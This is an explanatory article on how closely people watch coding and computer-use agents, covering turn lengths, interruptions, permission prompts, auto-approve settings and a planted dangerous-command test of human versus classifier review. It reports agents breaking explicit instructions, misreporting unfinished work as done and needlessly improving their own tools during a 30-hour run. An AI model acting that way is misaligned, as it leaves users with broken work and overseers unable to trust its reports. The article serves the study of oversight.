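# How much human attention coding and computer-use agents receive while they work

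## What counts as human attention to an agent, and how is it measured?

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools for searching a project's files, editing them and running commands. It takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action, and repeats this until it stops with an answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Computer-use agents work the same way, but act by clicking and typing in a browser or on a desktop. Both kinds can run for minutes or hours between human messages.

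People who build, buy and regulate these systems often rely on human oversight as the safeguard. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires humans to keep meaningful control over high-risk AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) argues that such frameworks assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. Day to day, oversight depends on whether anyone pays attention, by reading a command before it runs, following the agent's work or studying the finished code.

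### One task, from instruction to merged change

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that the checkout page rejects postcodes with a space in them. The shop's developer opens an agent in a terminal and asks it to fix the postcode check. Her message starts a *turn*, which lasts until the agent stops or someone stops it. The agent searches the project for "postcode", opens two files, edits one and runs the tests. Each of these steps is a *tool call*.

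Next the agent needs to install a software package. Depending on her settings, it may first show a *permission prompt*, which asks her to allow or refuse this one action. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Manual mode used to be the default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* conceded that a developer could not start a large task and walk away in that mode. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as risky. *Auto-approve* means any setting under which actions go ahead without a human answering a prompt. It may hand the decision to a second model, apply a standing rule such as "always allow test commands", or switch the checks off altogether.

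Halfway through, the developer notices that the agent has begun to rewrite the whole address form and stops it, which is an *interruption*. She types a narrower instruction, which starts a second turn. At the end of that turn, the agent reports that the check now works. She tries it, finds that the page accepts an empty postcode, and tells the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding conversations from public projects, uses the word *pushback* for a correction, rejection or failure report like this one, made after a turn has ended. A *session* is all the turns of one conversation.

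A session's *log* is the step-by-step record of its instructions, actions and results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the tool calls in the log that the agent executed from the agent's narration, the text in which it explains and reports its work. Someone who reads only the narration sees only the agent's account of what happened.

Finally the agent opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes that someone can review before merging them into the project. A colleague reviews and merges it. The pull request contains the changed code, but the commands the agent ran may have left no trace there. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, while the resulting code looks fine. For this reason, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, treat code review and action approval as two separate checks.

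A *cloud agent* works on another machine, so the developer can assign it the customer complaint and close her laptop. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works autonomously in a remote environment and produces a pull request, with every step viewable in logs. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* contrasts this with agents inside the code editor, which require the user's active participation during the session. A user can open a cloud agent's log while it runs, but the agent is designed to involve the human at the end.

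A *computer-use agent* works from screenshots instead of in a code editor. In the loop OpenAI's *Computer use* describes, the model receives a task and returns a list of actions, a surrounding program carries them out, and the model uses a new screenshot to choose its next move. A typical tool call, such as one in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, is a left click at a pair of screen coordinates. If the shop's owner has such an agent reorder packaging, the click on "Buy" makes the purchase without a pull request for the owner to review first, so an owner who checks afterwards finds out what the agent has already bought.

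### Four points at which a person can attend

Dhanorkar and colleagues, who interviewed developers about their habits, distinguish setting limits beforehand (a priori control), agreeing on a plan (co-planning), watching live (real-time monitoring) and reviewing afterwards (post hoc review).

People set limits before the agent has a task. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) lists the usual means: permission modes, lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and hooks, which are small programs that run at set moments and can block an action. Many developers also keep an instruction file in the project that tells the agent how to behave. Limits apply even when no one is watching, which makes them useful but also makes them poor evidence that anyone attended to a particular run. One rule can decide thousands of actions months after it was written, including some that its author never imagined.

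Agreeing on a plan comes next. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user approves. The user approves by choosing either "yes, and use auto mode" or "yes" with manual approval of each edit, so a single keystroke accepts the plan and sets how often the agent will ask from then on. Dhanorkar and colleagues count more than formal plans, since some developers split a job into small pieces, or write the crux of the code themselves and then hand it to the agent.

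Watching live means following tool calls as they happen, with the option to interrupt. Answering a permission prompt also counts as watching live because the task is under way, although the action waits for the answer. Reviewing afterwards means reading the changed code, testing it and checking the log. A reviewer can still keep bad code out of the project but cannot undo a message the agent has already sent. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a post for working engineers, Osmani (2026) warns of "summary substitution", where the agent's own summary of its work replaces the review.

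### Real-time attention and errors caught

*Real-time attention* is the share of an agent's running time during which someone is looking at its work and able to stop it:

real-time attention = (running time with a person looking and able to stop the agent) ÷ (total running time)

If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer watches the first three minutes, one minute in the middle and the last two, real-time attention is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. A colleague who reads the entire log the next morning does not raise this figure, because the colleague can no longer stop anything. A stop button on a phone in the developer's pocket does not raise it either, because the developer is not looking. A second AI model that screens every action does not count, because the measure covers only human attention. The measure excludes time the agent spends halted at a permission prompt from both the numerator and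 the denominator.

The figure measures attention given, but safety depends on *errors caught*, the share of an agent's mistakes and dangerous actions that a person notices in time to stop or correct. A developer can study every line of an unfamiliar program and miss the flaw in it, while another can spot a command that would wipe a folder after glancing at the screen for five seconds. A team with tight limits and thorough review might catch most of what matters with almost no real-time attention.

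Of the two, errors caught is also much harder to measure in ordinary use. Researchers can count the mistakes that people found, but the records don't include the ones everybody missed, so researchers can't calculate what share was caught.

### What each measure records, and how it misleads

Turn length is among the easiest figures to collect. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops because it has finished, asked a question or been interrupted. It measures how long a person could have been away, but not whether they were, since a developer may watch all of a forty-minute turn or read email during a forty-second one. Anthropic calls turn length an "imperfect proxy" even for autonomy. Turns get shorter when a faster model does the same job or an agent splits it among helpers working in parallel, and longer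 when tasks are more ambitious. An influx of new users can also shift the figures.

Usage data doesn't show when someone is silently watching an agent. Claude Code can export a count of active time to an employer's monitoring system. Anthropic mentions reading among the activities this count is meant to cover, but the part labelled "user" consists of keyboard interactions, so a developer who reads every line without typing will look much like one who is away from the desk. When Baumann and colleagues calculate session length, they exclude every pause of more than two minutes in which neither user nor agent acts. This is reasonable for a study of costs, but it can treat ten minutes of close reading as idle time. They also acknowledge that their measure of user effort, which is based on the number of characters typed, ignores reading and reviewing.

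The approval rate is the share of permission prompts that users allow. It does not show whether anyone read the prompts, since a perfectly attentive user with a well-behaved agent would also approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) takes a very high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but grants that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Claude Code can also record how long a prompt stayed open. Half a second is too short to read a long command, but three minutes does not show that the user read it, because they may have been away from the screen.

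Even counting human decisions requires care. Claude Code labels each permission decision with its source. If a developer answers a prompt with "don't ask again", the interactive program attributes that answer to the user and later matching actions to a setting. When the agent runs inside a script, the later actions are also attributed to the user, although no one answered a prompt for them. Versions before a 2026 update could log a prompt that failed for technical reasons as a refusal by the user. The approval rate covers only actions that still reach a person, so two teams can have the same rate even if one sees a prompt for every command and the other for one command in a hundred.

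Anthropic sees only individual tool calls, not whole sessions, from agents that its customers build. It had Claude judge from the text surrounding each call whether a human was involved. In manual checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none but almost never missed real involvement, so Anthropic treats the resulting figures as upper bounds. Anthropic cannot see human review that happens later in the customer's own systems.

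An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because a person who stops an agent midway was normally at the screen. But the interruption rate, the share of turns that a person stops midway, doesn't distinguish between reasons for stopping. Users interrupt Claude Code to supply missing context, but also because it is slow or hanging, or because they have had enough help to continue on their own. Stopping a frozen program shows that the user was waiting, but is little evidence that they were checking the agent's work. Some interruptions come just as the agent has finished its plan, and these should be counted as planning. A low rate could mean that nobody was watching or that the agent was reliable.

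Pushback shows that somebody examined a result after the turn was over, but it doesn't measure attention while the agent was working. Baumann and colleagues use a language model to sort messages into pushback and other kinds, and they warn against taking its labels at face value. Their collection also misses the cases of strongest disapproval, because if a user abandons the agent's output entirely, the session log never reaches the public project. The share of agent-written code that users keep is just as hard to interpret, since a higher share may come from better code or, as the researchers point out, from less scrutiny.

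Review comments are an obvious but imperfect measure of human attention to a pull request. A comment shows that a person or program reacted to the change, but a careful reader with no objections leaves none. When GitHub's cloud agent finishes, it adds the person who gave it the task as a reviewer, which GitHub notes triggers a notification, so a name in the reviewer field is not evidence of a review. GitHub also explains that people can mention the agent in a comment to start it on further changes, so a long thread may consist largely of new instructions.

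Surveys and interviews can capture the silent reading that logs miss, but they depend on memory and on people's willingness to admit that they skim. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up when they had actually taken 19% longer. People who misjudge their own speed by that much may also misjudge how closely they read. Online recruitment can also bring in unreliable responses. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions to their survey of agent users and kept 203. They discarded 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly, and five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. Another discarded answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that AI wrote it.

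Screen recordings capture behaviour more directly. They show whether the agent's window was in front and whether the user scrolled through a change before approving it. They cannot show where the user was looking, or whether the user was in the room. Eye tracking fills that gap with a camera that follows the user's gaze across the screen. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code reviewers that found a gap between their stated intentions and their actual behaviour. But people can look at a line without taking it in. Both methods suit short sessions with volunteers who know they are being recorded, which is when people are most likely to be on their best behaviour.

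A *planted test* measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. The researcher inserts a known error or dangerous action and checks whether the reviewer stops it. Ordinary use doesn't give this share because the total number of errors is unknown. Anthropic ran such a test, through a research vendor, on 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied.

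The set-up may bias the result in either direction. Testers may have been less careful because the code was not their own and they had little to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a stake in the outcome, since it published the test in support of its decision to replace prompts with an automated check. The test used a clearly dangerous command, and people might catch subtler mistakes, spread over a long code change, at a quite different rate. Researchers cannot simply plant more errors to find out, because a reviewer who meets one every few minutes starts looking for them. When a tester approves the dangerous command, researchers would also need an eye tracker to tell whether the tester never read it or read it and failed to see the problem.

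## How long do coding agents run, and how often does a person step in?

Usage logs cannot show whether someone is watching without stepping in, but they cover far more people than any recording or planted test. Anthropic and a group at Stanford have both used logs to measure how long turns last and count interruptions. Both found that most turns are short, but their results differ on how often the agent itself stops to ask a question.

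### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns across all interactive use of Claude Code over the preceding months. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, varying only between 40 and 55 seconds over the period, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

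The longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release. Anthropic reasoned that better models alone therefore hadn't caused the rise, and suggested that heavy users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

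Anthropic compared Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by the number of sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day or more, so the most experienced users in this study are also very heavy users.

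At the time, users had to turn on auto-approve themselves. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode, so even a newcomer's first session runs with few approval prompts. If the study were repeated, use of the setting would not be evidence of growing trust.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. (Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded.) Anthropic presents this as good news, but the drop in interventions could also reflect less checking. The drop is compatible with the rise in interruptions among outside users, because the number of interventions in a session also depends on how many turns the session has.

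### The same counts in public projects

Outsiders can check these figures against SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford gathered it from developers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and published their session logs alongside their code. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 projects, far fewer than Anthropic's data. About 69% of the sessions are from Claude Code. About 16% come from Entire's own project, so that company's habits strongly affect the data. The collection contains no private company code, and its contributors are early adopters who chose to be logged.

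For the comparison with Anthropic, the Stanford group used only the Claude Code sessions. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds and nine in ten ended in under a minute and a half, but the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%, so they objected roughly ten times as often after the agent had stopped as while it was running. This is unsurprising, since they typically had to wait only about 20 seconds for the result.

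The interruption count is fairly reliable because the log records interruptions, although about one in seven interrupted turns stopped at a finished plan. The pushback figure is much less reliable. The language model that classified the messages agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback at all for 79 of 100 test messages. If all its errors went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%. The definition of a correction also includes users changing their minds midway ("on second thought, skip the tests"), which doesn't mean the agent made a mistake. Pushback was most frequent, at 74%, in two kinds of work, one of them the visual design of web pages, where people often need to see a version before they know what they want.

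Developers interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, whether they had written all of the committed code, some of it or almost none. The interruption rate also stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, even as the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what users object to. They used 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, of which 5,785 come from an early version of SWE-chat, so their results are not fully independent of the Stanford group's. The rest come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, mostly from agents built into code editors. A language model searched these sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected or resisted the agent, and a second pass discarded nearly half of what it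 found as unsupported by the conversation, leaving 16,118. The most frequent complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for instance by declaring an unfinished task done. (An episode could fall under more than one heading.)

About nine in ten of these episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The logs show a resolution in only 9% of the episodes, and in 91% of those resolved cases the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only when a developer objected in the chat, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how often agents repair their own mistakes or what share of mistakes people catch. The study has no record of errors that the agent fixed unprompted, that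 the developer rewrote by hand without comment, or that nobody noticed.

In the same sessions, the median number of user messages was five for Claude Code, three for the editor-based agents Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and one for Codex. In at least half of the 517 Codex sessions, the developer gave a single instruction and never replied in that session, so these sessions could not include pushback even if the developer read the result carefully.

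### How often does the agent stop to ask?

When an agent stops to ask a question, it calls for its user's attention, even if the user wasn't watching. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that the gap widens on harder tasks. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic noted that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it stopped to ask. It asked in only about 3% of turns, and they were surprised that this was much lower than Anthropic's figure.

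The two groups were probably counting different things. Anthropic had Claude read a sample of 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons for stopping. The largest group, 35%, were stops to offer the user a choice between approaches. Others were requests for test results, for passwords or access, or for approval. An agent can do any of this in ordinary text, for example by ending its reply with "Shall I update the tests as well?" The Stanford group illustrates agent stops with a built-in tool, AskUserQuestion, which shows the user a structured set of options. SWE-chat contains 8,601 uses of that tool and about 229,000 user prompts, or just under four uses per hundred prompts. That is close to 3% of turns, which suggests that the Stanford group counted uses of the tool and treated a question typed at the end of a reply as an ordinary finished turn.

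The tool also makes turn lengths harder to compare. In SWE-chat, a turn continues after the user answers such a question, but Anthropic counts a turn as over when Claude asks one. The same work could therefore count as one longer turn in SWE-chat and two shorter ones in Anthropic's data, though the effect on the median should be slight because so few turns include questions.

Differences in the work may account for some of the gap. In SWE-chat, agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. A collection with more requests to explain or test code would therefore show fewer questions from the same agent. Because SWE-chat is public, someone could settle much of the disagreement by recounting the turns that end in any form of question. Until then, 3% is best treated as a minimum for the Stanford sessions.

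### Why the median misleads

Agents can spend much of their running time in long turns even when the median turn lasts only 20 or 45 seconds, because a turn of ten seconds counts as much towards the median as one of two hours. In an invented set of 100 turns, 99 last 45 seconds and one lasts 45 minutes. The median is 45 seconds, but the long turn takes up 38% of the total running time of about 119 minutes. A developer who watched all the short turns and left the room for the long one would have watched 99% of the turns, but her real-time attention would cover only 62% of the running time.

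Actual usage is lopsided in the same way. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records, up to the spring of 2026, from companies that use Jellyfish's engineering analytics. The median turn lasted one minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. (The method records whole minutes with a minimum of one, so a 20-second turn counts as a minute.) The longest 5% of turns therefore account for more of the agents' running time than the shorter half. In every hundred turns, the shorter fifty total at most 50 minutes, while the longest five total at least 59, since four of them last at least 8 minutes each and one lasts at least 27.

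Jellyfish also saw the longest turns jump in length after a model release, a pattern Anthropic had looked for and not found. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, early adopters' longest turns on it spiked above 150 minutes, then settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish Research suggests that users test the limits of each new model and then find a length at which long runs work reliably.

Jellyfish found low human involvement in 83% of the very longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. However, Jellyfish infers involvement from activity such as typing, and it ends a turn at the next human input. A turn can only become very long if nobody types anything, so low involvement in the longest turns follows almost from the definition.

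Session lengths vary even more than turn lengths. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a Microsoft Research study, covers 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions by 3.2 million users in June 2026. *87% Agent, 13% Human*, Vaughan's (2026) summary of the study, reports that the median session lasted 4.2 minutes and the mean 62.6 minutes, and that a tenth of sessions lasted nearly three hours or more. An average session contained about 41 model calls and 44 tool calls, which would leave the agent idle for most of an hour unless the calls were extraordinarily slow. A three-hour session may well consist of a few short turns with a long break between them.

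The study also found that the agent initiated 87% of the calls to the model and the user 13%, which is the result Vaughan's title refers to. The split would be the same if every user watched every step, so it doesn't measure how often users were absent.

The code editor Zed lets people use agents from many companies, and Zed's *Agent Metrics* (2026) covers 6.4 million turns by 15 agents. Among the ten most-used agents in early November 2026, GitHub Copilot had the shortest median turn, at 33.9 seconds.

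### Typical days and showcase runs

The longest running times on record from ordinary work come from OpenAI employees. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the running time of each person's Codex turns by day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex ran 2.5 hours of turns. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of turns in an average day, up by nearly 88% since early April. The total can exceed 24 hours because it includes agents working in parallel, and 71 hours is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

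A daily total does not show how long any single run lasted, since two and a half hours might be one long job or 200 turns of 45 seconds each. The study also counts pauses of up to 30 minutes as running time, so an agent that waits 25 minutes for a test to finish is counted as running throughout. Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI's staff are far from typical, since they face no usage limits and work among people who know the models well. Outside the company, daily running time was substantially lower, and the median user used Codex only occasionally during the day. But among the heaviest 1% of outside users, daily running time also grew over the study period, by about 25% on organisational accounts and 50% on individual ones.

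OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 70.2% of sampled individual users had made at least one request for a task that a language model estimated would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% for a task estimated at more than eight hours. These estimates don't measure how long agents run, since an agent might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. The percentages also don't show how often people hand over work of that size, because they count anyone who made even one such request.

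Some publicized runs have lasted for days. In February 2026, Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, announced agents that plan first and then finish larger tasks without human intervention. It limited them to its more expensive subscriptions (*Long-running Agents in Research Preview*). A few weeks earlier, Cursor's chief executive had announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser in a week without any human intervention, and that it "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. In *Share your experience with Long-running Agents*, a thread on Cursor's forum, early testers described one run that lasted more than 48 hours and another that its owner stopped after 30 hours because the agent was needlessly improving its own tools. That stop would count the same in an interruption rate as one made ten seconds into a turn.

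Such reports prove that an agent can keep going for days. They can't show how common this is, because people post about the runs that surprise them and nobody counts the rest. Even with agents designed to work alone in the cloud, longer conversations lead to a pull request more often. Cursor found that in June 2026 about a third of single-turn conversations with cloud agents led to one, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 turns or more. Some of that difference must arise because people keep talking to an agent when the work looks promising.

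*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes one developer's overnight run, in which agents built 11 features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. An agent acting as manager approved each plan and merged the code after other agents had reviewed it, so agents filled every role in which a person might have stepped in. Blahunka had another agent assign each second of the night to an activity. The model was thinking or writing for only 26% of the time, and two-thirds went on tests of the app's screens and checks in a simulated phone, so a person watching would have spent most of the night waiting. Jellyfish Research found similar waiting in the longest turns in its data, including an agent that ran for over three hours because an automated build had not finished, and another that did nothing but run a scheduled check every ten minutes.

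In the large samples, a typical conversation has three to five user messages, and the agent works for less than a minute or so after most of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, reports about four turns in a typical session. The study includes only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Anthropic's turn-length study has the same limit, and Johnston and colleagues leave out turns that run as part of a batch script. A person is least likely to be present during these excluded runs, so the published figures probably overstate how much human attention agents receive.

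### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Users both auto-approve and interrupt more as they gain experience, which Anthropic interprets as a change in how they oversee the agent rather than a loss of oversight. In its account, new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, a pattern that "indicates some form of active monitoring". This interpretation matters because Anthropic goes on to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action.

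Experienced users stopped the agent in nearly twice as large a share of turns as less experienced users did, which is some evidence that they were still watching it. If they had turned off the prompts and stopped paying attention, the rate should have dropped. But it could also have risen without anyone watching more closely than before.

Fewer prompts could produce part of the rise. In Manual mode, a user who dislikes a command can refuse it when the prompt appears. With auto-approve on, the same user has to interrupt. The objection is the same, but it now counts as an interruption. To see how far this could go, suppose that people's habits under each setting never change, that sessions under both settings have equally many turns, and that only the share of auto-approved sessions grows, from 20% to 40%. For the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt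 1% of turns with prompts on and 21% with prompts off:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A twentyfold difference is hard to believe. It would also mean that the early adopters in SWE-chat, who interrupted 4.5% of turns, used auto-approve for fewer than one turn in five. The switch from prompts to interruptions probably explains some, but not all, of the rise.

Longer turns could explain more. Each action gives the user another chance to notice something and stop the agent, so a turn with more actions is more likely to end in an interruption even if the user is no more alert. If the chance of an interruption at any one action is *p* and a turn has *n* actions, then

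chance that the user interrupts the turn = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In Anthropic's study of expertise, a novice's prompt set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. If both had a 1% chance (*p*) of interrupting at each action, novices would interrupt 4.9% of turns and experts 11.4%. The actual interruption rate rose from 5% to 9%, which would take turns only about 1.8 times as long at a constant *p*. At 12 actions per turn, a 9% rate corresponds to a chance of about 0.8% per action, lower than the novices' 1%. Experienced users could therefore be paying slightly less attention to each action and still produce the curve Anthropic published.

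This calculation shows only what is possible, because expertise in the second study is not the same as experience with Claude Code. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, so an accountant who knows exactly what a script must do can count as an expert without ever having programmed. The rating was also based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so using it as evidence that experts correct the agent more would be circular. The figure needed here is the number of actions per turn for users with 10 sessions and for users with 750.

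Anthropic notes in a footnote that harder tasks are an alternative explanation. Experienced users may bring more challenging work, which needs more human input however they supervise it, and in Anthropic's data, people interrupt more often as tasks grow more complex. In its data on agents built by customers, however, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may be behind many of the complex tasks. Both suggestions are plausible, but both could be true even if no one monitors the steps they no longer approve.

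The curve also compares different people, since those who gave up after ten sessions count toward the figure for new users but not the one for veterans. If the people who stay are those who like to steer the agent, the interruption rate will rise with experience even though no individual has started interrupting more often.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude sorted by cause, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

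Anthropic's figures make it unlikely that experienced users as a group have stopped paying attention, but they don't show how closely those users watch compared with beginners. Anthropic could narrow this down with data it already holds by calculating interruptions per action for the same people over time, with the permission setting and task difficulty held constant. If interruptions rose because turns got longer, that rate should stay flat or fall. It should increase if users have shifted to active monitoring, because they would now step in by interrupting the agent instead of by responding to permission prompts.

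The timing of interruptions would be even better evidence of monitoring, because someone who is monitoring an agent should stop it soon after it goes wrong and mostly leave it alone when it is on course. Researchers could mark the first mistaken step in each turn of the public SWE-chat logs, then count how many more actions the agent completed before the user stepped in and how many turns containing a mistake ran to the end. Since 78% of the contributors supplied more than one session, researchers could also follow some of them as they gained experience.

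Researchers would need screen recordings to detect when people watch an agent without intervening. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) has a suitable method for analysing them. It divides each recorded session into non-overlapping states and distinguishes visible attention to the agent while it reads files, edits or runs commands from later review of its output. It counts events such as stopping the agent or rejecting a change on a separate scale. Applying this method to recordings of the same developers' tenth and five-hundredth sessions would show whether they spend more time monitoring as approval prompts disappear. Researchers could then plant a dangerous command in a few auto-approved turns to test whether developers who monitor more are also more likely to stop the agent.

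## Do people read the actions they are asked to approve?

A permission prompt halts the agent, so a distracted user is most likely to look then. When the agent in the checkout example asks to install a software package, the developer can allow it once, allow it and choose "don't ask again", or refuse.

How much she learns depends on what the prompt shows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial agents display the raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?" Even a command shown in full can hide its effects. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A developer can read every word of that prompt and still not know what will happen unless she opens the file. The same study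 examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (A few reports involved both.)

### Ways round the prompt

Claude Code users have several ways to stop the approval prompts. An *allow-rule* is a line in a settings file that lets every command matching a pattern run without approval. A rule for "npm test" covers one fairly harmless command, but a rule for "python" followed by anything covers every program the agent could write in Python, including one that deletes the project or uploads it somewhere. Choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt has a similar effect. *Bypass mode* removes nearly all prompts, although Claude Code still stops for a few actions, such as the most destructive deletions.

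In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. If these are percentages of all active users (the wording is slightly ambiguous), almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limits. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes people who did so only once, so the 25% better indicates how much work ran without prompts.

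OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users let every command beginning with "python" run without approval. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with approval checks switched off.

One developer told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Blanket permission can also be sensible where a bad command can do little damage. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the researchers' survey questions on permissions, 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. But 22% refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time.

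### What a 97% approval rate can show

When Claude Code asks for approval, users grant 97% of its requests. Anthropic believes many of them click by reflex, and that may be true, but a reviewer that examines every request can also approve nearly all of them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Codex with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed approval. A second AI model assigned to review those 720 approved 713, or 99%. A 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with careful review, although this doesn't show that Claude Code users are careful, since the products, users and requests differ.

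An approval rate doesn't show which prompts people refuse, and that is what matters. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and two users each approve 97% of the total. One reads every prompt and refuses all 10 dangerous ones, plus another 20 for other reasons. The other refuses 30 at random and stops, on average, 0.3 of the dangerous ones.

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of single actions, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. With so many rejections, users must be reading at least part of many plans. But the two rates measure different kinds of refusal. Anthropic ends each plan with the option "No, keep planning", which lets the user say what to change, so rejecting a plan is often just a request for another draft, while refusing a command usually means that something is wrong with it.

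A plan also gives the user more to object to. If a plan has *n* steps and the user independently objects to each with a probability of 3%, then

chance of rejecting the plan = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

For a plan of 16 steps, the result is 39%. A user who scrutinized every step equally could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. Real plans vary in length, and objections aren't independent, but the difference between the two rates could be much larger than the difference in attention.

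### What happened when the command was dangerous

Anthropic's planted test avoids this problem because every tester saw one command that deserved refusal. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused it, or 13.6%. The classifier, as Anthropic calls auto mode's reviewing model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
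|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5% (bottom row). They stopped 15% of the commands that the check also blocked. People and software tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, at least with reviewers as inattentive as these.

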